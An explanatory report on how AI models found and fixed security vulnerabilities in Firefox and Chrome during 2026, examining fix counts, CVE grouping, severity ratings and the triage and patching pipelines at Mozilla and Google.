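# AI bug finding and fixing in large software projects: the evidence of benefit and how it bears on AI's risks

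## What is claimed, and how a bug gets from discovery to repair

AI bug finding uses large language models, the kind of program behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, to search software for mistakes and propose repairs. Programmers have automated parts of this search for decades. In 2026 the models became good enough that some large projects began fixing security problems many times faster. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the Firefox browser received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

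Some people conclude from such numbers that AI is already repairing important software at a scale people never managed, and that this benefit is a reason to continue developing AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that AI able to patch code by itself could clear away decades of neglected, buggy software (Breaking Defense, 2026). Kimball (2026) argued in *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American* that if the United States had stopped building data centres a decade ago, hostile actors abroad might have been the first to find the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has now found. In August 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* made a similar argument against proposals to halt AI development.

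The conclusion combines four claims: the bugs are real, someone fixes them, the software becomes safer or cheaper to make as a result, and this gain bears on whether AI development should go on.

Each of these claims can be false even when the ones before it are true. A language model can write a convincing report about a bug that does not exist, and Mozilla's engineers point out that such a report takes almost no effort to produce but a good deal of time to answer. A real bug can remain in the software long after someone reports it. *Using LLMs to secure source code* (Anthropic, 2026) states that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97.

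The further claim that repairing bugs will lead to safety is disputed. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," the Firefox team wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about). The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, assuming defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that cyberattacks would continue even if every bug were fixed. Whether AI development should continue also depends on its risks and on how much of the repair work existing models could do.

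### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the people who handle them

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly. Many bugs are only a nuisance, such as one that makes a window freeze. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, such as reading private files or taking over a computer. One common type in browsers is the "use after free", in which the program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. If an attacker can put their own data into that memory before the program uses it again, they may be able to change what the program does.

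A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for a July release of the Chrome browser, lists one as "Critical CVE-2026-17650: Use after free in Compositing". The listing gives the severity, the catalogue number, the type of mistake and the affected part of the browser. The release contained 370 security fixes, and Google may restrict the details of each until most users have the update.

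CVE entries are a poor way to count fixed bugs, because one entry can cover many bugs and some fixed bugs get no entry. Mozilla filed 316 Firefox bugs under three CVEs in one release. According to figures relayed on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026), 88 of the 97 patched vulnerabilities on Anthropic's list had a CVE or an equivalent notice on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the projects fixed the other nine without publishing a notice.

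Each project rates the severity of its own vulnerabilities. Mozilla uses four ratings. It rates a vulnerability high if an attacker can trigger it through something users normally do, like opening a web page, and critical if the bug is also public or attackers are already using it. The rating is moderate if the victim would have to do something unusual, and low if the bug is an annoyance such as a harmless crash.

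A high severity rating does not mean that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't try to build one and instead rates bugs by the kind of crash. In most cases an attacker would need to chain several such bugs together to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Outsiders' ratings need even more caution. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) warns that AI tools tend to inflate severity because they don't know how people set up and use the software.

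Maintainers settle these questions. They decide what goes into a software project and answer its bug reports. Google and Mozilla pay staff to do this, but much open-source software depends on volunteers. A maintainer starts with triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. Triaging one Chrome report used to take a person from 5 to more than 30 minutes, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). AI has increased the number of reports partly through duplicates. As Aniszczyk and colleagues describe, a dozen people running the same tools may all report the same bug in the same week.

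### Fuzzing, and how a language model differs

Until recently, Mozilla's automated bug searches relied largely on fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Developers usually build the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so the findings are easy to verify. Fuzzing doesn't require knowing what the program is for, but it tests only the code that its inputs reach, and some parts of a browser are much harder to reach than others.

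A Firefox bug that fuzzers missed for years illustrates the limit of fuzzing. A table cell on a web page can span several rows, and Firefox stored a related number in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing larger than 65,535. Firefox capped the span a page could request, but a span of 0, which means "stretch to the end", bypassed the cap. A table with that setting and more than 65,535 rows overflowed the field. Generated inputs will almost never combine the two, but someone reading the code can find the bug by noticing the small field and the gap in the cap.

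Language models work in this second way, from the source code, as human security researchers do. In Mozilla's early experiments, engineers gave risky code to GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and asked for vulnerabilities. The models only read the code, and they returned so many false positives (reported bugs that turn out not to be bugs) that the method was impractical at scale.

Others got similarly weak results before 2026, with some successes. In 2024 an AI agent in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a vulnerability in the widely used database SQLite without human help, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. In 2025 researchers at UC Berkeley tested models on 188 open-source codebases with CyberGym, a benchmark they had built. The models found 17 new bugs but only about 2% of all the flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents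 are getting better at writing code*. Meanwhile maintainers were receiving a stream of AI-written reports they called "slop". Aniszczyk and colleagues saw a marked improvement only a few months into 2026.

Mozilla attributes the change to better models and better harnesses. A harness is the software around an AI model that lets it read code, run tests and check its own findings. Mozilla's harness starts many temporary machines at once and gives each a single file to search. It tells the model on each machine, in effect, that the file contains a bug and to find it. The model reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, and writes a test case, which is an input or short program meant to trigger the bug on demand. Then it runs the test case against the real browser. If nothing breaks, the model revises or drops the guess, so most of the speculation never reaches a person.

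AI bug finding and fuzzing overlap. Mozilla built its AI harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, and both methods produce an input that breaks the program. Google still finds fuzzing especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

Some teams add a second AI agent to check the first. Anthropic advises giving the checker the finding and the code but none of the first agent's reasoning, and having it start by assuming the finding is wrong. Among the teams Anthropic worked with, this roughly halved the share of findings that no attacker could use. Requiring the checker to build a working attack as well brought false positives close to zero.

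Those figures come from a company describing its own customers' results, and the same guide includes a case that counts against them. One team's findings all reproduced, but the developers who owned the code still dismissed 40% of them. The dismissed bugs depended on an attacker controlling something that the project had decided to trust. For example, a program may crash on a corrupted settings file, but if only the computer's owner can edit that file, an attacker gains nothing. Running a test case cannot settle whether such a bug matters, because that depends on what the software is for.

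### From candidate to installed fix

Google describes the life of a security bug in five steps, from discovery to the moment the user's browser restarts with the fix. For comparing public figures it helps to cut the process more finely and keep the finder's work apart from the maintainers':

1. Candidate: a model or tool has flagged a suspected bug, and nobody has checked it.
2. Reproduced: a test case makes the bug happen on demand.
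3. Reported: the finder has sent it to the maintainers, usually in private.
4. Confirmed: the maintainers accept it as a vulnerability.
5. Patch written: a person or a model has drafted a change to the code that is meant to fix the bug.
6. Patch merged: the project has accepted that change into its code.
7. Release shipped: a version containing the patch is available to users.
8. Update installed: the user is actually running it.

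Real cases do not always follow this order. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers checked a few Firefox findings by hand, after which Mozilla encouraged them to send the rest in bulk, unchecked. The meaning of "confirmed" also varies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 827 serious vulnerabilities as confirmed that Anthropic had not yet reported to any maintainer. Outside security firms had done most of the checking. In the list above, only maintainers can confirm a vulnerability, and the confirmed rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that they accept as vulnerabilities.

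Writing a patch and getting it merged are separate stages because a patch can leave the vulnerability partly open or cause a regression, breaking something that worked before. Ben Asher and colleagues had their tools try to trigger the original bug again after each proposed fix and then run the project's ordinary tests, but they still advised maintainers to review the patches as they would any stranger's code.

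The last stages matter because once a patch is visible in public code, attackers can study it, work out what was wrong, and attack people who have not updated. The time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed is called the patch gap. A fix normally takes weeks to get from Chrome's public code to the version most people run, although Google moves severe ones faster. Chrome then downloads the update automatically but applies it only on a restart, which many users put off.

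An invented example shows how much the totals can differ. Suppose a browser project runs an AI harness over its code for a month and gets 1,000 candidates, of which 500 reproduce. Many of the 500 come from the same mistakes, so the maintainers receive 300 separate reports. They confirm 200 as vulnerabilities, 50 of them rated high. Another 60 are real bugs with no bearing on security, and 40 describe intended behavior. By the end of the month the project has merged patches for 150 of the 200 vulnerabilities, and the new release includes 100 of those patches. The release also includes 30 fixes for vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported. The project files its 100 AI-found fixes under two CVE entries and gives the other 30 one each.

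| What the project counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities flagged by AI | 1,000 |
| Reports to maintainers | 300 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities with a high rating | 50 |
| Patches merged | 150 |
| Security fixes in the release | 130 |
| AI-found security fixes in the release | 100 |
| New CVE entries | 32 |

Of the reports, 87% described real bugs and 67% described vulnerabilities, while 20% of the original candidates led to a confirmed vulnerability. Each of these is a correct success rate. If half the users have restarted their browsers a week after the release, the 100 AI-found fixes protect only that half.

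Real announcements differ in the same way. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) has 22 in the headline and "more than 100 bugs" in the first sentence, both for the same two weeks of searching. Ben Asher and colleagues counted 112 reports from that work. Of the 22 vulnerabilities, 14 were rated high-severity.

### What the evidence can show

Most of the public evidence consists of bug trackers, release notes, CVE entries and the running totals that AI companies publish. These sources are good evidence of what maintainers accepted and shipped, but weak evidence of what would have happened without AI. Whoever publishes a total also chooses which stage between discovery and repair to count, and several of the best-known totals come from companies that sell the models.

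Controlled tests set the task beforehand and compare results against a known answer, so they can give a success rate, whereas a project's records give only a count of successes. However, the known answers are often public. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) explains that PatchBench, a 2026 test of AI repairs to C and C++ code, needed measures to counter the models' memory of the original fixes. Results also depend heavily on which bugs the testers choose.

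Field data cover what happens in ordinary use, such as how much software programmers release once they have AI tools or how often attackers succeed. Only such data can show whether software has become cheaper to make or its users safer, but many things change at once in the field, so it is hard to isolate the cause. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in a year. AI may have made those attackers more productive, or the most active attackers may have been the ones who adopted it.

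## Firefox: hundreds of security bugs fixed in a month

The Firefox fixes grew out of a test of an AI model. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, the benchmark from UC Berkeley, and the company wanted a harder test. It chose Firefox because the browser is complex and people had already searched it thoroughly for bugs. Researchers asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce old Firefox CVEs in old versions of the code. The model reproduced a high percentage, but Anthropic could not rule out that some of them were in its training data.

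To remove that doubt, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the current version of Firefox and asked it to find vulnerabilities nobody had reported. They began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, because they could study it separately from the rest of the browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. Three researchers confirmed it, and Anthropic sent Mozilla a report with a patch Claude had written. Meanwhile, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

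The search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla had told Anthropic to send every crash without first working out whether it mattered. Mozilla issued vulnerability identifiers (CVEs) for 22 of the reports, and Axios described the other 90 or so as crashes and logic errors with no bearing on security. Most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* acknowledges that "skepticism is earned" for AI-written bug reports, but the engineers trusted these because each came with a short test case, a detailed demonstration of the problem and a proposed patch.

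Mozilla's engineers then built their own harness and began by using Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, called a sandbox, that has little access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox escape lets an attacker who already controls that process take over the main Firefox process, which has far more access. At first the engineers watched each session as it ran and adjusted the instructions. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), its staff found dozens of vulnerabilities beyond those Anthropic found.

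Mozilla's chart of security fixes, as transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison, shows the monthly total rising from 25 in January to 61 in February and 76 in March. Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

### How Mozilla's pipeline works

The harness that writes and runs test cases is one part of a longer process, which Mozilla calls a pipeline. A bug goes through it as follows:

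1. **Choosing where to look.** Engineers pick files and functions to search, using their own judgement and some automated signals.
2. **Starting the jobs.** The harness searches many files at once, with a separate job for each.
3. **Testing the guess.** The model writes a test case and runs it. When it is looking for a sandbox escape, it may alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process through some other bug.
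4. **Removing duplicates.** Each job saves its findings in shared storage, and Mozilla compares them with the bugs it already knows about.
5. **Triage.** Staff check what is left, rate its severity and track it alongside Firefox's other bugs.
6. **Patching.** Developers write a patch and review it.
7. **Release.** Staff test the patch and see it through to a version that users receive.

Writing the test case can take some ingenuity. One bug appeared only when Firefox looked up a web address and received a particular sequence of replies from a hostile server. The model had no such server, so it intercepted the computer's lookup functions and made them return those replies. Another bug required a person to pick a colour from a menu, which an ordinary test cannot do, so the model changed the menu's code to imitate the choice.

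Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse a harness like this but would have to build most of the remaining steps themselves, since each project has its own tools and way of handling bugs. Mozilla adjusted its version over many rounds with the engineers who received the reports. Once the pipeline worked, changing the model was trivial. In May, Mozilla planned to extend the search to new code, with a model checking each patch as developers added it to Firefox.

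### What the 423 fixes were

Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 258 in the whole of 2025. The April total includes 271 fixes in Firefox 150 and 41 for bugs that outsiders reported. Mozilla's own staff found the other 111 bugs. The three middle figures below are approximate because Mozilla said these 111 split roughly into thirds.

| Where the bug came from | Fixes in April 2026 |
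|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods at Mozilla | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

By this breakdown, the AI pipeline found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four in five. AI's true share may be higher, because some of the outside reporters probably used AI too.

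Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also fixes the less serious bugs, partly because they are mistakes anyway and partly because an attacker who gets through one layer of protection might be able to use them. The total depends on how hard Mozilla searched as well as on the quality of the code, so it doesn't by itself show that Firefox's code is poor, although a commenter on Schneier's blog concluded that it was. A fair comparison with another browser would need the same search of that browser's code.

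The announcement also confused people who tried to check it. For each release Mozilla publishes an advisory, a public notice that lists the vulnerabilities it fixed. The one for Firefox 150 listed far fewer than 271 new CVEs, because Mozilla gave each outside report its own CVE but grouped the bugs that its own staff had found. Three grouped entries covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 was 45 more than Mozilla had announced, because the groups also included bugs that staff had found by fuzzing, by reading the code or with other models. Anyone who searched for Anthropic's name would have found only three separate CVEs, for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier.

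Anthropic wrote that its 22 vulnerabilities were more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025, but Mozilla's chart shows 31 fixes for April 2025 and 26 each for March and October. Anthropic most likely counted each group of bugs as one vulnerability, which would explain the difference. If so, its claim that the 14 high-severity ones equalled almost a fifth of the 2025 total is also too generous.

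Each grouped entry listed the bugs it covered, so outsiders could still count them. But the grouping made it hard to judge how serious the bugs were, because Mozilla keeps the detailed reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. For most of the 271, outsiders had to rely on Mozilla's own rating.

Mozilla's high rating is a cautious guess, based on the kind of crash and the assumption that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. This avoids dismissing dangerous bugs as harmless and leaves staff more time for fixing. It also means that some of the 180 bugs probably could never have been part of a real attack.

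To test how easily a model could attack Firefox with such bugs, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities from the February reports and asked it to use them to read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working attacks. Both worked only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox and some other protections. This result is more evidence of Opus 4.6's limits than of the bugs being harmless. By October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had reported, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, working attacks that an open-weight model built from Firefox's published fixes.

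The ratings can also make a bug look less dangerous than it is. On its public advisories page, Mozilla defines a critical vulnerability as one that lets an attacker run code and install software, and a high one as one that gives access to data from other sites. In practice, Mozilla rates a bug critical instead of high only if it is public or attackers are already using it, so a bug rated high may be as severe as one rated critical.

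### Two of the bugs, and an attack that failed

In May, Mozilla published 12 of the reports early because of the interest in its announcement. It picked them from different parts of the browser and called the selection somewhat arbitrary, so they show some kinds of mistake the models found but may not be typical.

One 20-year-old bug was in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for turning structured data into web pages. XSLT has a function that looks items up in an index, which Firefox keeps as a table in memory. A page could make one lookup start another before the first had finished. If the second lookup made the table grow, Firefox moved the table to a new place in memory and released the old one. When the first lookup resumed, it went on reading from the old place. Each lookup worked correctly by itself, so to see the problem, a programmer reading the function would have had to consider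 what happened when one lookup ran inside another.

Another bug involved wallpaper images. Opening an image file is risky because a malicious file can exploit a mistake in the code that decodes it. The models found that an attacker who controlled a sandboxed process could make the main process decode any image by sending it as a wallpaper. The attacker would need one bug to take control of the sandboxed process and another, which Mozilla described as hypothetical, in the image decoder. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find this kind of mistake because it doesn't have to cause a crash. Finding it requires understanding which parts of the program should trust which others.

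The pipeline's logs also recorded the models trying many times in 2026 to escape the sandbox by a method that an earlier design change had blocked. In JavaScript, many objects share a template called a prototype, and a change to the prototype affects all of them. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in the main process. Mozilla responded by freezing those prototypes by default instead of fixing each route separately.

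Mozilla's engineers wrote that seeing a redesign block the models' attacks was more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs. This is good evidence that redesigning software can stop a whole class of attacks, including ones that an AI model attempts. But the models found a gap in another defence, RLBox, which isolates third-party code inside Firefox. The gap was in its checks on values leaving the isolated area.

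### Who did the fixing

The pipeline automated much of the search for bugs, but people did a large part of the work of fixing them. More than 100 people contributed code, an average of roughly four of April's fixes each. Others triaged reports, tested patches, managed releases or built the pipeline. *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length a post by Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who wrote that the team had been "working around the clock" since February. Holley told other software teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else" and predicted that defenders could now win.

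AI models wrote some of the patches. Anthropic's first reports included patches from Claude, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, write that Mozilla uses models both to identify and to fix security bugs. But Mozilla's account of April doesn't give the number of patches that models drafted, or the number of those drafts that developers accepted without major changes. April's total is therefore strong evidence that AI can find bugs in a large and heavily tested program, but much weaker evidence that AI can fix them. According to a July conference talk on the same work, Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), language models can speed up some security tasks, but people have to review the results.

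### Better models, better tools or more work

Between January and April, Mozilla changed the model and its tools and had its staff work much longer hours, so the monthly figures allow only a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to the increase.

In February and March, the strongest model Mozilla used was Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, and Mozilla's harness was still new. Fixes rose to about three times the 2025 average. Part of that increase came from tools and expertise. After Anthropic had found 22 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, Mozilla's staff set up the search themselves and found dozens more. The failure of Mozilla's early experiments doesn't show much about whether models or tools mattered more, because those models were weaker and had no way to test their guesses.

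In April, Mozilla added a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to a pipeline that already worked. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes that month and the other models for about 37. This suggests that most of the gain came from the new model, but the eight-to-one ratio probably overstates its advantage. Mozilla may have run Mythos Preview on much more of the code, and had already fixed many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 could find. Mozilla published no comparison in which both models had the same files and the same budget.

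The April figure also overstates how many bugs Mozilla was finding per month. The chart records when Mozilla shipped each fix, and a single release could include the results of a search that had taken longer than a month. The 41 outside reports were nearly twice the 2025 monthly average from all sources, which suggests that people outside Mozilla also raised the April figure by searching harder or with better tools.

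According to TechSpot's summary, Holley argued that heavy fuzzing or an elite security researcher could in principle have found the same bugs, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is finding them cheaply and in large numbers. In practice, neither had found some of these bugs in the 15 or 20 years they had been in Firefox. The most likely explanation for April's total is that the stronger model found most of the additional bugs, and that Mozilla could fix them within weeks only because it had already built the pipeline and had staff willing to put other work aside.

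### Firefox after April

Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, and later releases support this. Those releases are hard to compare with April's because Mozilla has since changed how often it releases Firefox and how it counts bugs.

Until the summer, Mozilla released a new version of Firefox about every four weeks. In September it moved to a faster schedule, and its advisories for October and November show a major version every two weeks. Fixes now reach users sooner, but each release covers half as much time.

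Mozilla also stopped grouping bugs in its advisories. In June, while it still grouped them, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) listed 42 vulnerabilities for one Firefox update. By October, a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) said that every bug found by Mozilla staff would have a separate advisory entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer said the reason was a possible change to the rules for assigning CVEs. They also warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies do not have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they find themselves, and some browser makers assign none. Under the new practice, the 316 grouped bugs in Firefox 150 would have produced 316 entries instead of three, with no difference in the browser's safety.

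The totals since then have stayed far above those of 2025. Firefox 157, released in late September, fixed 76 vulnerabilities (Antipov, 2026, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*). Firefox 158 fixed 77 on 13 October (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Together the two October versions fixed 244 vulnerabilities, a little over half of April's total and about nine times the 26 fixed in October 2025.

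Press accounts disagreed about OpenAI's part in finding the 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credited OpenAI's tools with all of them. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) checked the credits in Mozilla's advisory and found that 41 of the 167 named OpenAI, with 34 of those naming Codex Security, the company's bug-finding agent. Tamindir's figure is more reliable because it comes from the advisory. Tamindir also reported that Mozilla rated 108 of the vulnerabilities high, 52 moderate, 7 low and none critical.

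The figure of 41 is still a poor measure of how much AI contributed. Mozilla's advisories credit whoever reported a bug but do not record how they found it. Of the first 20 entries in the Firefox 158 advisory, nine credit Mozilla, six credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI and five credit other researchers. The Mozilla entries could have come from the AI pipeline, fuzzing or an engineer reading the code. AI therefore found at least 34 of the bugs listed for Firefox 159, and probably many more.

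In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 vulnerabilities, which the company sent to Mozilla with suggested fixes. The count is OpenAI's own, but Mozilla has credited the company by name in several releases since Firefox 154 in August, so it has clearly accepted many of OpenAI's reports. The 81 may include some of the 41 in Firefox 159, so adding the two numbers could count some bugs twice.

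何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a Taiwanese news story from late November, reported that 27% of Firefox's engineering effort now goes into fixing security vulnerabilities, compared with about 10% a year earlier. The story cites only "foreign media" and does not explain how effort was measured, so these percentages are less certain than the counts in Mozilla's advisories.

If these figures are about right, the share of engineering effort spent on security fixes has risen a little under threefold, while the number of fixes has risen about ninefold. Each fix would then take roughly a third as much work as before, which is plausible when a report arrives with a working test case and sometimes a patch. Even so, about a sixth of Firefox's engineering effort has moved from other work to security fixes within a year. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is fairly optimistic about this tradeoff.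 He argued in the same story that AI is advancing fast enough for engineers to fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. According to the story, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla their advanced models for free. A project without that arrangement would have to pay to find bugs as well as fix them.

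## Chrome and OSS-Fuzz: Google's automated finding, triage and patching

Google makes both the Chrome browser and its own AI models, so it could build the whole process, from finding bugs to fixing them, inside one company. On 30 July 2026 it reported that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. New versions came out about every four weeks at the time, so those 23 covered nearly two years. The average rose from fewer than 47 fixes per version to 536.

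### Searching the code

Google's security staff had worked with language models for about three years before this. In 2023 they used models to help fuzzers reach more of Chrome's code. In 2024 they worked with Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, on Naptime, which gave models special tools for studying vulnerabilities. Big Sleep, an AI agent developed with help from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, followed in 2025 and found bugs in Chrome's graphics code and its JavaScript engine, V8. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a harness that used Google's Gemini models to search much more of the browser. Google says the harness was more efficient and produced fewer false positives, but has not published a rate.

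One of the bugs this harness found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Like Firefox, Chrome runs website code in a sandboxed process, which Chrome's developers call a renderer. The renderer has to send the main browser process a request for anything that needs wider access, and the browser process has to check each request in case an attacker has taken over the renderer. In this case the check was too weak, so an attacker who controlled the renderer could make the browser process read files on the user's computer.

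SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the bug as CVE-2026-3545, a flaw in the code for navigating between pages that Google fixed in Chrome 145. The bug scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for vulnerability severity, although an attacker would first have needed to take over the renderer through another bug. Like Firefox's wallpaper bug, it causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect. For many on the Chrome team, it confirmed that AI could be good at finding vulnerabilities.

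The team then improved the harness by building a reference collection of all Chrome's known CVEs and the full history of changes to its code, so that the models could use information missing from their training data. Such a record can help a model recognise a mistake that developers have already fixed elsewhere. The harness can also switch between open-weight and proprietary models, and it searches the same code repeatedly because a model may miss a bug on one pass and find it on the next.

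Google also encourages developers to write SECURITY.md files that explain which parts of the program may trust which others. A separate "critic" agent reads these files. The files could reduce the number of findings that reproduce but don't matter, which were a problem for one of Anthropic's partner teams.

Google lets the models that search for bugs read the source code but not run it. They work on machines with no general internet access and can open only files in the folders assigned to them. Unlike Mozilla, Google runs test cases later, during triage.

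### Triage and repair

By March 2026, Google had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. It changed its reward programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, to favour bugs it was not finding itself. It also automated much of the triage.

The triage system first removes spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a Chrome vulnerability. If a report includes a test case, the system runs it on the affected operating systems and browser versions. It then works out when the bug entered the code, rates its severity and sends the report to the developer responsible for that part of Chrome, who can change the rating. Google estimates that the system saves developers hundreds of hours a month, though it says the saving is hard to measure. The estimate is plausible, since 600 reports at half an hour each would take 300 hours.

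To repair a bug, a fixing agent drafts several patches and a critic agent chooses the best one. The two agents then work in a loop, like a programmer and a reviewer, until the patch works and follows Chrome's coding rules. Other agents write tests for the patch and check that those tests run on every system Chrome supports. Google says this can save weeks of a developer's time. A developer then reviews the patch.

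By July, models were drafting patches for most vulnerabilities, a count that includes any drafts developers threw away. Google did not say how many of the 1,072 fixes came from those drafts, how many drafts developers rejected or rewrote, or how many fixes caused regressions. The total is strong evidence that Google repaired many more bugs than before, but it does not show how much of the repair work AI did. The speed of the increase doesn't show this either, since Mozilla's fixes increased more steeply with more than 100 people contributing code.

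Google also uses Big Sleep and CodeMender, a DeepMind agent that writes security patches, to check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. A small change in one place can make safe code elsewhere unsafe. In May the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one that Google described as critical. Chrome's developers were therefore still introducing at least 20 vulnerabilities a month, but each version contained far more fixes than that, so most of the fixes were probably for older mistakes.

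### The counts through 2026

The table shows the number of security fixes in Chrome releases during 2026. The counts for Chrome 144, 145, 146 and 149 come from Mondoo (2026), a security company that republishes Google's release notes, and the count for Chrome 148 comes from Heise's *Google Chrome*. The counts for the two later updates come from 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome」に今週2回目のセキュリティ更新、83件のCVEに対処、うち5件は「Critical」* (2026) and Schäfer's *Google Chrome 158*. The late-July count is from SecurityWeek, and the rest are from Google's own notes.

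| Release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 144 | 13 January | 10 |
| Chrome 145 | 10 February | 11 |
| Chrome 146 | 10 March | 29 |
| Chrome 148 | May | 127 |
| Chrome 149 | 2 June | 429 |
| Late-July release | July | 370 |
| Chrome 152 | August | 327 |
| Chrome 155 | 6 October | 247 |
| Chrome 156 | 20 October | 353 |
| Chrome 157 | 3 November | 213 |
| Update to Chrome 157 | 11 November | 83 |
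| Chrome 158 | 17 November | 204 |
| Update to Chrome 158 | 1 December | 229 |

The number of bugs fixed in a Chrome version's first release is lower than the version's total, because Google fixes more in later updates. For example, Google fixed another 33 in Chrome 149 on 16 June.

The numbers are smaller in the autumn because by October Google was releasing a new version every two weeks, so the first release of each version covered half as much time as before. The releases in the table from 6 October to 1 December contain 1,329 fixes, more than Chrome 149 and 150 together. The true figure for those eight weeks is higher, because the table leaves out some updates, including one on 9 November that fixed a zero-day.

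Google puts severe fixes directly into the version that most people are using, and the counts reflect this. *Chrome 158 Patches 204 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that 68 of the 204 vulnerabilities, a third, were critical or high severity. In the December update, 203 of 229 were, or almost nine in ten.

The release notes also give the date of each bug report. All six critical bugs fixed in Chrome 156 had been reported 17 days or less before its release. The critical bugs fixed in Chrome 152 included six that Google's staff had reported in late May, more than eleven weeks before its release. Three of the six were in code for Chromecast, Google's device for playing video on a television, so they may not have threatened most users, but the notes don't explain the delay. A less serious bug fixed in the same version had been reported in September 2021. Google's estimate that triage,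 repair, testing and release take one to two days evidently doesn't apply to every bug.

### Who found the bugs

Google gives each of these bugs its own CVE and names whoever reported it, so outsiders can count them more easily than the grouped bugs in Firefox 150. Google credits its own staff and tools with 299 of the 327 fixes in Chrome 152, or 91%, and with nine of the ten critical bugs. These credits do not show how much AI contributed, because they also cover bugs that Google found by fuzzing or by reading the code.

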